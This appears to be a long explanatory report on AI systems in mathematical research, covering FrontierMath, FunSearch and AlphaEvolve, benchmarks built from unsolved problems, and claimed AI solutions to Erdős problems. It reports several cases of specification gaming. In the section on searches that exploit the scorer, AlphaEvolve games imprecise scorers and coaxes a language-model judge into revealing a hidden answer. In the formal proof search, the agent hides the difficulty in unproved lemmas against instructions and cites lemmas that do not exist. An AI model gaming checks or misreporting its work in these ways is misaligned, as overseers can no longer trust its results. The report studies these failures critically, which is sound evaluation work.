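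Problem authors saw this repeatedly in later solutions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved two Tier 4 problems by the combinatorialist Jay Pantone with numerical shortcuts, in which a solver computes many cases, spots a pattern and trusts it. Ono judged GPT-5.2's solution to one of his problems favourably but found the explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Another author suspected that models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. If they had tried, as he had to in his own research, they might have noticed that the truth was more subtle. The answer check caught this weak reasoning only because the assumption was false.

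The answers vary in how well they resist such shortcuts. One contributor, commenting on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, had treated resistance to guessing as a central constraint, but says that another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had not fully understood the requirement. A pattern that holds for a hundred cases usually holds for all of them, so a solver can guess from the pattern and be right far more than 1% of the time without a proof.

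The last Tier 4 problem to be solved was also one of Pantone's, and this time GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. That similarity is better evidence of mathematical ability than the score, because a lucky extrapolation would have scored the same. But Pantone had to read the solution to establish the similarity, and nobody has published such a reading for each of the other problems.

The format also excludes problems whose answer is a proof. A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true has no answer key and cannot tell from a numerical answer whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Epoch AI has since built harder tests from unsolved problems. One of them, FrontierMath Erdős, requires models to write a full proof in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the test's 68 problems and the other four models in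 the study solved none.

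## Evolutionary search on constructions that a program can score

FrontierMath's checking program compares a model's answer with one that a mathematician worked out beforehand, so it can't check answers to unsolved problems. Some unsolved problems ask for an object, such as a dense packing of circles or a large set of points that avoids some pattern. A program can measure how good such an object is even if nobody knows the best one. In December 2023, seven months before AlphaProof's silver medal, Google DeepMind used this kind of scoring to get new results on open problems from a language model. In its method, evolutionary search, the model repeatedly rewrites programs, and their scores determine which ones are kept.

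### How the loop works

Each of the 81 cards in the game SET has four features (number, colour, shape and shading), and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a "set" if, in every feature, they are all alike or all different. Mathematicians call a collection of cards that contains no set a cap set, and they want to know how large one can be. In the real game, the largest has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 possible cards, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch, DeepMind's first such system, had 496.

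A smaller version, with three features and 27 cards, is enough to show how the search works. Each card is a list of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2.

1. A person writes a simple program. It goes through the cards in order of priority and takes each one unless it would complete a set with two cards already taken. A short function assigns the priorities, and the search will change only this function. At first it gives every card the same priority, so the program takes the cards in numerical order.
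2. The scorer runs the program, checks that the result contains no set, and counts the cards. The first program takes the eight cards made up only of 0s and 1s, because any card with a 2 in it completes a set with two of those eight. It scores 8.
3. A database stores the program with its score.
4. The language model receives a few of the best functions so far, with a request for a better one.
5. Suppose the model writes a function that favours certain cards: those whose third digit is the remainder after dividing the sum of the squares of the first two digits by 3. Exactly nine cards fit this rule, and no three of them form a set, so the new program scores 9. With three features no cap set is larger. With eight, the new function would go into the next prompt and the loop would continue.

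Most of the language model's rewrites crash or score worse, and the search discards them, so the model's hallucinations are fairly harmless. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao writes that poor scores eliminate most hallucinations, while a few add enough variety for the search to escape a local optimum.

The model's weights never change, so it can improve on earlier programs only because they are in its prompt. A new search starts with nothing from the previous one.

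### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced FunSearch (short for searching in the function space). For eight features it found a cap set of 512 cards, 16 more than the previous record. A program can check this with very little work, because any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set with them, so it only has to look up one card for each of the 130,816 pairs. Google DeepMind (2023) described the results as the first discoveries made with a language model on open problems in the mathematical sciences. The famous open question about cap sets is how fast the largest one grows as the number of features rises. FunSearch only raised a lower bound on that rate, so some press reports exaggerated when they said it had solved a famous problem.

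AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same loop to larger programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch rewrites one function of up to 10 to 20 lines and samples millions of rewrites, while AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of rewrites. It also reports that AlphaEvolve benefits from a stronger model, while FunSearch does no better with a larger one.

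AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice, on a 4-by-4 matrix cut into blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49. Saving one more multiplication matters because a program can cut a large matrix into blocks, cut those blocks again, and save something at every level. The number of multiplications for n-by-n matrices then grows roughly as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81. Methods with much lower exponents exist, but they are faster only on impossibly large matrices. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by expanding the 48 products and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. Other mathematicians soon found a 48-multiplication method that avoids complex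 numbers.

Calling a large language model takes far more computation than testing one packing or one set of points. So for most problems, AlphaEvolve's users have the model write programs that search for a good object instead of programs that build one directly. The scorer gives each program the best object found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it, then rates the program by the size of the improvement. A single call to the model can then lead to millions of trials.

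### The study of 67 problems

Georgiev, Tao and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported both failures and successes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

The improvements are often small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. On a 64-by-64 grid, it found 112 points of which no three form an isosceles triangle. The previous record was 110, and the researchers who set it had suspected that 112 was possible but had not found such a set after many months of trying.

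The 36 matches are weaker evidence of ability than they look, because some of the problems had known solutions. On several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve guessed the right function within one or two rounds, probably because the language model recognised the problem. Tao writes that the team had to disguise such problems heavily to make AlphaEvolve experiment at all. One apparent discovery, a four-dimensional construction, was essentially the same as one in a paper by Bukh and Chao that the team had not known about. Tao could not tell whether the system had drawn on that paper or reached the construction independently. The 23 improvements are safer evidence, since nobody had published those objects.

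Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians on the team, told Quanta that an expert in the right area could have found any one of the results in a few months. He was impressed that the team, without being experts in many of the areas, got comparable results in a day or two each. The paper similarly concludes that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had put in the time to find the right combination of standard ideas, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. AlphaEvolve did not disprove any major conjecture.

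People supplied some of those ideas. For the grid problem, the team told AlphaEvolve that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetric, with most points near the edge. Another problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose running sums, taken at any regular spacing from the start, stay between −2 and 2. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before it slowed down. With a hint about the sequence's structure, it reached 380 in the same time, but the maximum is 1,160. In a third case, the team told it only that a better construction existed, and it quickly found much better ones. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it.

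They also tried Problem 6 from the 2025 Olympiad, a tiling problem that no AI system solved at the contest. They asked for one program that works on a grid of any size and showed the model its own tilings of small grids to help it spot a pattern. AlphaEvolve found the construction that the language models had missed, which gives the minimum number of tiles for every grid whose side is a perfect square, including the contest's 2025. But the team had scored the programs only on perfect squares, the sizes for which the neat pattern exists, and results on other sizes were inconsistent. AlphaEvolve also can't prove that a tiling with fewer tiles is impossible, which is the harder half of the problem.

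Other researchers soon beat some of AlphaEvolve's records. One problem is to find how much larger a set of differences can be than a set of sums, as measured by an exponent. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 whole numbers. Two later papers raised it to 1.173050 and then 1.173077 with methods closer to those used before AlphaEvolve. On another problem, AlphaEvolve improved a bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two mathematicians then reached 0.9016 with a standard optimisation technique, and a longer run of AlphaEvolve, which found the same kind of technique, reached 0.961. A small gain on a lightly studied problem may therefore reflect how little effort people had put into it more than the system's ability.

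The most interesting result of a search may be something that its score did not measure. In October 2025, five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations with a large d-invariant, and it wrote a program of about 50 lines. One of them noticed that the program simplified to about five lines when the number of objects being permuted was a power of two. By analysing those lines, the group found very large, regular structures, higher-dimensional cubes, that nobody had noticed in 50 years of work on permutations.

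### Searches that exploit the scorer

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores highest, so it also finds the scorer's mistakes. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at equal distances from it. The team's first scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve promptly put many vertices in almost the same place, so the scorer counted their distances as equal.

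A subtler case asks how few triangles a network of points and links can have, given the share of possible links it contains. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, which is a curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The scorer plotted each one as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, and there a straight line between two points on it passes below it, through combinations of link share and triangle count that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and got an area smaller than the true minimum. The team noticed the error because Razborov's answer was known. On an open problem, the same score might have looked like a new record. The repaired scorer joins the points only with lines that follow from a proved inequality.

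Language models are especially weak scorers. In one game, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could, at a penalty, ask questions of a cheap language model that knew it. The best programs worded their questions so that the model revealed the function, instead of asking informative questions. The team then restricted the model to answering yes or no.

Safer scorers use exact arithmetic, and worst-case bounds wherever they approximate. For the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner in a corridor, the scorer counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the move. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known best area.

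Estimates of how long it takes to set up a problem differ. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours for a typical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues may have needed less time because their mathematical problems came with precise definitions and they could reuse scorers from one problem to the next.

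### Open versions of the method

AlphaEvolve is not publicly available, so other groups have built their own systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published figures, so the two systems may have had very different amounts of computation. Under equal budgets, CodeEvolve beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites newer systems, including EvoX, from March 2026, which applies evolution to the discovery process itself.

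### Tests made of unsolved problems

The same idea can be used to test models on unsolved problems. Since no answer key exists, the test-maker needs problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Wang and Motwani (2026) call this property the generator–verifier gap in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. If the solutions were proofs in ordinary prose, specialists would have to read every attempt by every new model.

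A Hadamard matrix shows how much harder it can be to find an object than to check it. It is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in a 668-row table in moments. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the table, and for years 668 was the smallest size for which mathematicians expected a Hadamard matrix to exist but had not found one. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 found in July 2026 was also much harder to find than to check.

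HorizonMath, a benchmark by Wang and Motwani, has about a hundred mostly unsolved problems from eight areas. Some require a better bound or a new construction, and others an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. When it was released, most leading models scored under 10%. The checker accepts a formula if it agrees with the number to many digits, which is strong evidence but not proof. A model could also pass by writing out the digits. To prevent this, a language model has to judge whether a proposed formula is a real one, and relying on that judgment is the same weakness the guessing game has.

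FrontierMath: Open Problems, from Epoch AI, began as a pilot in early 2026 and had 50 problems by the end of July. Mathematicians proposed the problems, each of which had to have resisted serious attempts to solve it. The easiest tier, "Moderately Interesting", requires that a problem be at least ten years old and that two independent teams have worked on it. This is a much better guarantee of difficulty than most of the 67 problems had. Epoch AI tests each problem's checking program on variants with known solutions. Models get four attempts per problem, with Python, a command line and web search.

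Some of the problems probably have no solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* puts the share at 10% or more, and Epoch AI hopes it is under 40%. A program can confirm that an object has the required property but can't confirm that no such object exists. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, so if the conjecture is true, every model will fail on it. An object may also exist but be too large to check. Epoch AI removed one problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. A model that fails on every problem may be weak or may have had nothing to find, so its raw percentage has no clear meaning. Likewise, AlphaEvolve may have failed to disprove several famous conjectures only because they are true.

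Epoch AI withdrew two other problems in July 2026 because their checkers could reject correct solutions. One asked for a surface with many singular points, and the other for an algorithm that recognises which knots a single crossing change can untie. This kind of error is harder to notice than one that a search exploits, because a wrongly rejected solution looks like an ordinary failed attempt. Epoch AI removed two more problems after deciding that a solution would not be important enough.

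By August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic had reported the Hadamard matrix with 668 rows that the benchmark asked for, crediting three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. Another problem, on realising the symmetry group M23, was harder to classify because its solvers said that the human and AI contributions could not be sharply separated. Epoch AI first marked it as solved by humans. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone.

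Anyone can buy access to the checkers, and so far only OpenAI has. Unlike OpenAI's copy of the original FrontierMath solutions, a checker does not reveal answers, because nobody knew the solutions when the benchmark came out. But a search or reinforcement learning run needs a checker, so a company that has one could use as much computation as it likes on a problem before the public test.

### Whether the search shows difficulty transfer

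The evolutionary search doesn't train the language model, so any difficulty transfer comes from what the model learned beforehand. Some evidence suggests that this earlier learning matters. Georgiev and colleagues found that, on a simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a much more expensive one to do as well, and cost only a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on easier problems from the effects of model size and wider knowledge.

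Much of the search's success also comes from the score, which lets it build on small improvements. These serve the same purpose as easier variants of a contest problem did for AlphaProof. A search that has found a cap set of size 500 can keep any program that reaches 501, so it doesn't have to jump straight to 512.

A score guides the search better when it changes gradually, as one of the 67 problems shows. Seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can be arranged so that each touches all the others. A scorer that only counted touching pairs would give a near miss the same score as an arrangement that is far off. The team instead added up the squares of the amounts by which each pair misses, so that every small adjustment changes the score. AlphaEvolve reduced this total to around 10^−23 in two hours, close enough that known techniques could probably turn the result into a proof. An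 earlier, rigorous computation of one such arrangement took four months of processor time. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve never got the total below 0.003, most likely because no such arrangement exists.

Most theorems offer no such path, because an incomplete proof has no natural score, and adding correct lemmas may not bring it closer to the goal. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and so don't fit this format. Even when a single counterexample would disprove a conjecture, the score may be of little help. A conjecture of Erdős and Gyárfás says that certain networks must contain a loop whose length is a power of two. The team had AlphaEvolve search for a counterexample by minimising the number of such loops, but it did not find a network with none.

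A fairer test of the language model's contribution would give an ordinary optimisation program the same scorer and amount of computing. The closest comparison in the study came afterwards, when Damek Davis tried a range of optimisation methods on a constant that AlphaEvolve had improved from 1.50992 to 1.5032, and could not improve it further. But on the problem of sums and differences, mathematicians who returned to the older methods beat AlphaEvolve's record by a wide margin.

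## Erdős problems: from found papers to new proofs

Evolutionary search improves constructions, but most open problems ask for a proof. Since late 2025, people have tried language models on Paul Erdős's problems more than on any other collection of such problems. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. He offered money for solutions to many of them, from $10 to several thousand dollars. The first big claim about AI and these problems came from mistaking old proofs that a model had found for new ones. Later claims rest on real proofs, but it is often hard to tell how difficult the problems were.

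### What "open" meant on Thomas Bloom's website

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to remember which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put the list online for his own convenience and half expected nobody else to use it. In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals, students and hobbyists formed around it. A year later the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

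Erdős scattered his questions over many papers and letters, and the solutions are often just as scattered. Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the label "open" therefore meant, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. It did not mean that anyone had tried to solve the problem.

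The open Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty, which a count of solved problems does not show. Problem #397 was listed as open until January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that it turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the IMO team, so examiners had expected teenagers to solve it in one sitting. Problem #90, the unit distance problem, went unsolved for 80 years despite attempts by leading mathematicians.

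### The claim of October 2025

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to check the literature when he entered one of the open problems, and the model identified a published paper that answered it. Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from a university post to work for OpenAI, and together they used the model to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven, Scientific American reports.

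Sellke posted that the ten problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Fortune (2025) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found papers that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post. The Decoder notes that its wording had made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself.

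The searches were still useful, because a solution may be in a paper whose title doesn't identify the problem. Sawhney and Sellke mention one from 1976 called *On a problem of P. Erdős*. A keyword search is nearly useless for finding such a paper, whereas a model can recognise that one of its theorems answers the question. But the searches aren't evidence of difficulty transfer, since the model looked the solutions up.

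The episode also made later claims harder to defend against the charge of contamination. A model may have read forgotten papers in training, and a search that finds no older proof doesn't rule that out.

A few weeks later, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, ran into a version of this problem while giving batches of open problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Problem #333 and wrote that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a language model had on its own solved an Erdős problem that people had not. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was his second of the kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

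### Problem #728

By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem #728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. With a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, for example, 720 divides 1,440, and the gap is 2.

Taken literally, the question is trivial. If a equals n, both products are n! × b!, so one always divides the other, and the gap is b, which can be arbitrarily large. Erdős and his three co-authors can't have meant that, so the people on Bloom's forum had to work out the intended question. The natural reading excludes such cases by keeping a and b well below n. The gap should then be compared with log n, because Erdős had proved that if a! × b! divides n! alone, the gap can't exceed a fixed multiple of log n.

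The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proved a tightened version of the problem. Sothanaphan (2026) gives the theorem in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many examples have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The gap can therefore exceed any chosen multiple of log n, and in these examples a and b are both close to n/2.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k for an unknown number m, so the gap is k. It then considers the primes one at a time.

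1. After cancelling common factors, the task is to show that one binomial coefficient, (m + k choose k), divides another, (2m choose m). This holds if no prime p occurs more often in the first than in the second.
2. A classical theorem of Kummer says that p occurs in (2m choose m) exactly as many times as there are carries when someone adds m to itself in base p. For m = 3 in base 2, the sum 11 + 11 has two carries, and (6 choose 3) is 20, which is 2 × 2 × 5.
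3. It is therefore enough that, for every p, the addition has at least as many carries as the highest power of p that divides any of the numbers m + 1 to m + k.
4. For primes above 2k this is automatic. For smaller ones, a digit of at least p/2 always causes a carry, and on average at least a third of the digits of a random number are that large. High powers of p rarely divide any of the k numbers.
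5. A count shows that, between a large number M and 2M, fewer values of m fail for some prime than there are values altogether. At least one value therefore works for every prime at once.

Carl Pomerance had already used the same idea, that digits in base p behave as if they were random, to show that for any fixed k, n + k divides (2n choose n) for almost all n. Sothanaphan describes the new proof as similar, except that k grows with n and the divisor is a binomial coefficient instead of n + k. An expert who knew Pomerance's paper and cared about the question could probably have made that extension.

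Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, turned the argument into a Lean proof, and Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to help turn the Lean proof back into readable mathematics. The Lean check settles whether the theorem is true, but people on the forum had to judge whether it answers Erdős's question. They also gave feedback on a first attempt, searched the literature and simplified the proof. Tao accordingly wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", and added that similar results by similar methods had turned up. He also noticed that the same argument works for gaps far larger than any multiple of log n, which the model had missed.

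Tao was more emphatic about Problem #281, which Neel Somani solved with GPT-5.2 Pro. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Earlier proofs may have influenced the answer, but Tao considered the model's proof rather different.

### Problem #1196

On 13 April 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro another problem from the site without knowing its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model worked for about 80 minutes and took another 30 to write a paper. Price sent the result to Barreto, who realised it was special.

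A primitive set is a collection of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(a × log a) for every member a, which gives about 0.91 for these four numbers. Jared Duker Lichtman proved in his doctoral thesis that no primitive set has a larger total than the set of all primes, which gives about 1.64. Problem #1196 is a 1966 conjecture by Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Lichtman had tried to prove this but could only show an upper bound of 1.399 for large x.

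Mathematicians later restated the model's idea as a random walk that starts at 1 and keeps multiplying by randomly chosen factors, so each number on the path divides the next. A primitive set can contain at most one number on the path. If the path passes through each large number n with probability close to 1/(n × log n), then the sum of 1/(n × log n) over a primitive set of large numbers is close to the probability that the path meets the set, which is at most 1.

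The difficulty is to find a walk with those probabilities. The right walk is easiest to describe in reverse, where each step divides the current number. From 12 it divides by 2 with probability log 2/log 12 (about 28%), by 4 with the same probability, and by 3 with probability log 3/log 12 (about 44%). Earlier work in effect used a walk that always divides by the largest prime factor. That walk visits the wrong numbers too often, and on its own it gives a bound of about 1.78 instead of 1.

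Mathematicians rated this result above the earlier ones partly because specialists had tried and failed to solve the problem, and they also valued the method. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) used random walks of this kind in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* to prove a second conjecture from 1966, Problem #1217, and to settle two other open questions about primitive sets. The walks also gave a shorter proof of the main theorem of Lichtman's thesis. In a blog post of the same name, Tao (2026) writes that the technique is very natural in retrospect but that nobody had explicitly used it. A group at the company Math Inc. checked a version of the proof in Lean.

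There are reasons to rate the model's contribution lower. Tao told Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everyone had made "a slight wrong turn at move one" and that the problem was maybe easier than expected. Lichtman called the raw output quite poor, and experts had to extract the idea from it. The formula behind the walk was also well known in neighbouring areas. The model applied a familiar tool where specialists habitually used a different one. That is a valuable ability, but it may not require longer or deeper reasoning than the problems the model trained on.

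Luck may have played a part too. In the forum discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, participants commented on the published summary of the model's reasoning. The model considered a random path early on, dropped the idea, looked for counterexamples and then returned to the random path. The summary leaves out the function that defines the successful walk, so readers couldn't tell how the model arrived at that function. Tao tried several similar walks, found that their natural formulas didn't give what the proof needed, and wrote that the AI had been "lucky" in a sense. Another participant replied that there is a good reason this walk works, but suspected that the model found it partly by luck.

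Price solved Erdős problem #1196 with one prompt. He had been giving the model Erdős problems as a pastime, and the number on which he got no result is unknown. Running the same prompt a hundred times would show how much his success depended on luck, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Tao's record of AI contributions

Tao started a public page that lists AI contributions to Erdős problems, including full and partial solutions, searches for old papers, and proofs formalised in Lean. A solution that looked new belongs in a different category once somebody finds an older proof, as happened with #333 and #397. When Tao announced the solution of #728 in January, he noted that in most previous cases a solution had later turned up in the literature.

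In the first months, the record consists largely of solutions found in existing literature. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column since October, mostly by searching the literature. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries as they stood at the end of June 2026 and found 77 problems under literature search alone, counting each problem once even if it had several table rows.

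Such a list doesn't show how often attempts fail, because people seldom post their failures, as Tao warned. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a database that also records failed attempts, and according to The Decoder it showed success rates of only one to two percent.

In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind published a run on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Its Gemini-based agent solved four of them and found old solutions to nine more. Jiang and colleagues explain that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because the 13 mix new solutions with old ones and nobody had checked that the other problems were really open.

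### Nine of 353

A test using Lean gives a clearer count of the problems attempted. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problem statements then listed as open in a public collection of Lean conjectures. The agent solved nine, or 2.5%.

In this system, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise Lean files in response to error messages and can call AlphaProof to fill gaps. Evolutionary search needs a way to rank unfinished files, but Lean can only accept or reject a finished proof. The team therefore borrowed a method in which a cheaper model compares the files in pairs and judges which looks more plausible, clear and novel. The system converts these judgments into chess-style ratings, and the search tends to continue from highly rated files. It stops working on an unsolved problem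 after 3,000 rounds.

The nine Lean statements fall under seven problem numbers, because #12 and #741 account for two each. Two of the nine, listed under #26 and #138, are variants of the main question, and Erdős never posed the one under #26. The other seven statements, under five numbers, answer something he asked.

Some of these are substantial. Problem #125, which dates from 1996, concerns the sums of two numbers, one with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question is whether the share of whole numbers up to N that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. The agent proved that it does not, because the share comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4. One part of Problem #12 had been open since 1970, and several papers had addressed it. Problem #152,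 by contrast, needed only an elementary counting argument.

The team estimates the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but this leaves out the 344 failures. In failed attempts, the agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in different words, even when the instructions forbade it. In other cases it relied on lemmas that it described as known results but that did not exist. A reader might have missed both faults in an ordinary-language proof, but Lean does not accept a proof with a gap.

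The team later gave the nine solved problems to simpler agents. One was a plain loop in which Gemini writes a proof, Lean checks it and Gemini revises it. With 100 independent attempts per problem, this loop solved all nine, though on the hardest ones it cost two to five times as much as the full system. Nobody ran it on the other 344 problems, so it might have solved some that the full system missed. The loop solved none of the nine when run with either of two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof by itself also solved none.

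### Mis-stated problems

The same run exposed mistakes in the problem statements. Erdős often wrote "density" without saying which kind he meant. The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of whole numbers up to N that the set contains, and this limit may not exist. The lower and upper densities, which always exist, are the smallest and largest values that the share repeatedly gets arbitrarily close to as N grows. The agent first proved versions of #125 and one part of #741 that used natural density. Bloom's site then changed the wording to lower density for #125 and upper density for #741, and the agent proved the corrected versions too.

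A correction can also reopen a problem. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on a question about sums of powers and got an Olympiad-style proof. He concluded that the system had solved a version of the problem, but not the intended one. Bloom has had to choose the most sensible reading of many questions himself, so the accepted statement of a problem sometimes changes after a system has solved it.

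Tsoukalas and colleagues met the same difficulty outside the Erdős collection. Problem 57 on number theorist Ben Green's list of 100 open problems asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent settled it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't prove that version directly, so people used numerical experiments to find a candidate counterexample, and the agent proved that it works.

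Gemini translated 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean. As an added safeguard, the agent had to prove that the Lean definition gives the right first few terms of a sequence before attempting the conjecture about it. It proved 44 conjectures (9%) that reviewers judged both correctly translated and new. That is more than three times its rate on the Erdős problems, as one would expect if most of the sequence conjectures had received less attention.

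### Easy pickings or new ability

Liu writes that mathematicians generally regard the January solutions as low-hanging fruit, and much evidence supports this. Many of the problems were minor and forgotten, so their decades on a list are little evidence of difficulty. The first solutions used standard methods, often close to published ones. Success rates were low, as expected if people try every problem on a list that mixes a few easy ones with many hard ones.

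This explains why these particular problems were solved, but not the timing, since the list had been public since 2023 and older models had the same access to it. Part of the reason is that far more people were trying after Bloom's comment section opened in August 2025 and publicity that autumn brought in many newcomers. Better prompting also helped. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was. Price then had a fresh copy of the model check each answer, and repeated this until the solution passed. Some early failures may therefore be due more to the prompts than to the models' limits.

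The comparison by Tsoukalas and colleagues is better evidence of new ability because it changes only the model and keeps the problems and the loop the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all nine problems, and the two smaller models solved none. GPT-6 Astra's lead on FrontierMath Erdős also suggests new ability. Neither result isolates the effect of training on easier problems, and neither does AlphaEvolve's comparison of cheap and expensive models.

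Human effort is a poor measure of difficulty for most problems on the list, because people had put hardly any effort into them. It is a better measure for #1196, where specialists had spent years on related questions. Even there, Tao's remark about a wrong turn suggests that people found the problem hard because they had spent years learning the usual first step, which a model has not done.

In the most prominent case, an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture behind Problem #90 in May 2026, while Tsoukalas and colleagues were writing that most Erdős problems remained out of reach. Neglect can't explain this result, because the problem is one of Erdős's best-known questions.

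## Controlled tests on unpublished and open research problems

Most AI solutions to Erdős problems became known through announcements, and people seldom announce failures. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) made the same criticism of most of the public evidence. He wrote the usual claim about AI as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research-level tasks with some rate of success. Announcements name the tool and the task, but often omit the number of attempts, the computation, the human help and the overlap with earlier literature.

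Two projects tried to provide this missing information in 2026. First Proof used problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and FrontierMath Erdős used problems that nobody had solved.

### What the missing numbers hide

A company might give a model 1,000 open problems and announce only the ten it solved. If those ten were neglected problems that needed only a standard argument, the 990 failures would show that the model solved nothing harder. Without the failures, the ten solutions would look like a fair sample of what the model can do.

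An older model may also succeed if it gets enough attempts and computation, as results on the 2025 Olympiad problems showed, so a success can't be attributed to newer training until both are known. Human help can supply the one step that was beyond the model, leaving it with work no harder than its training problems.

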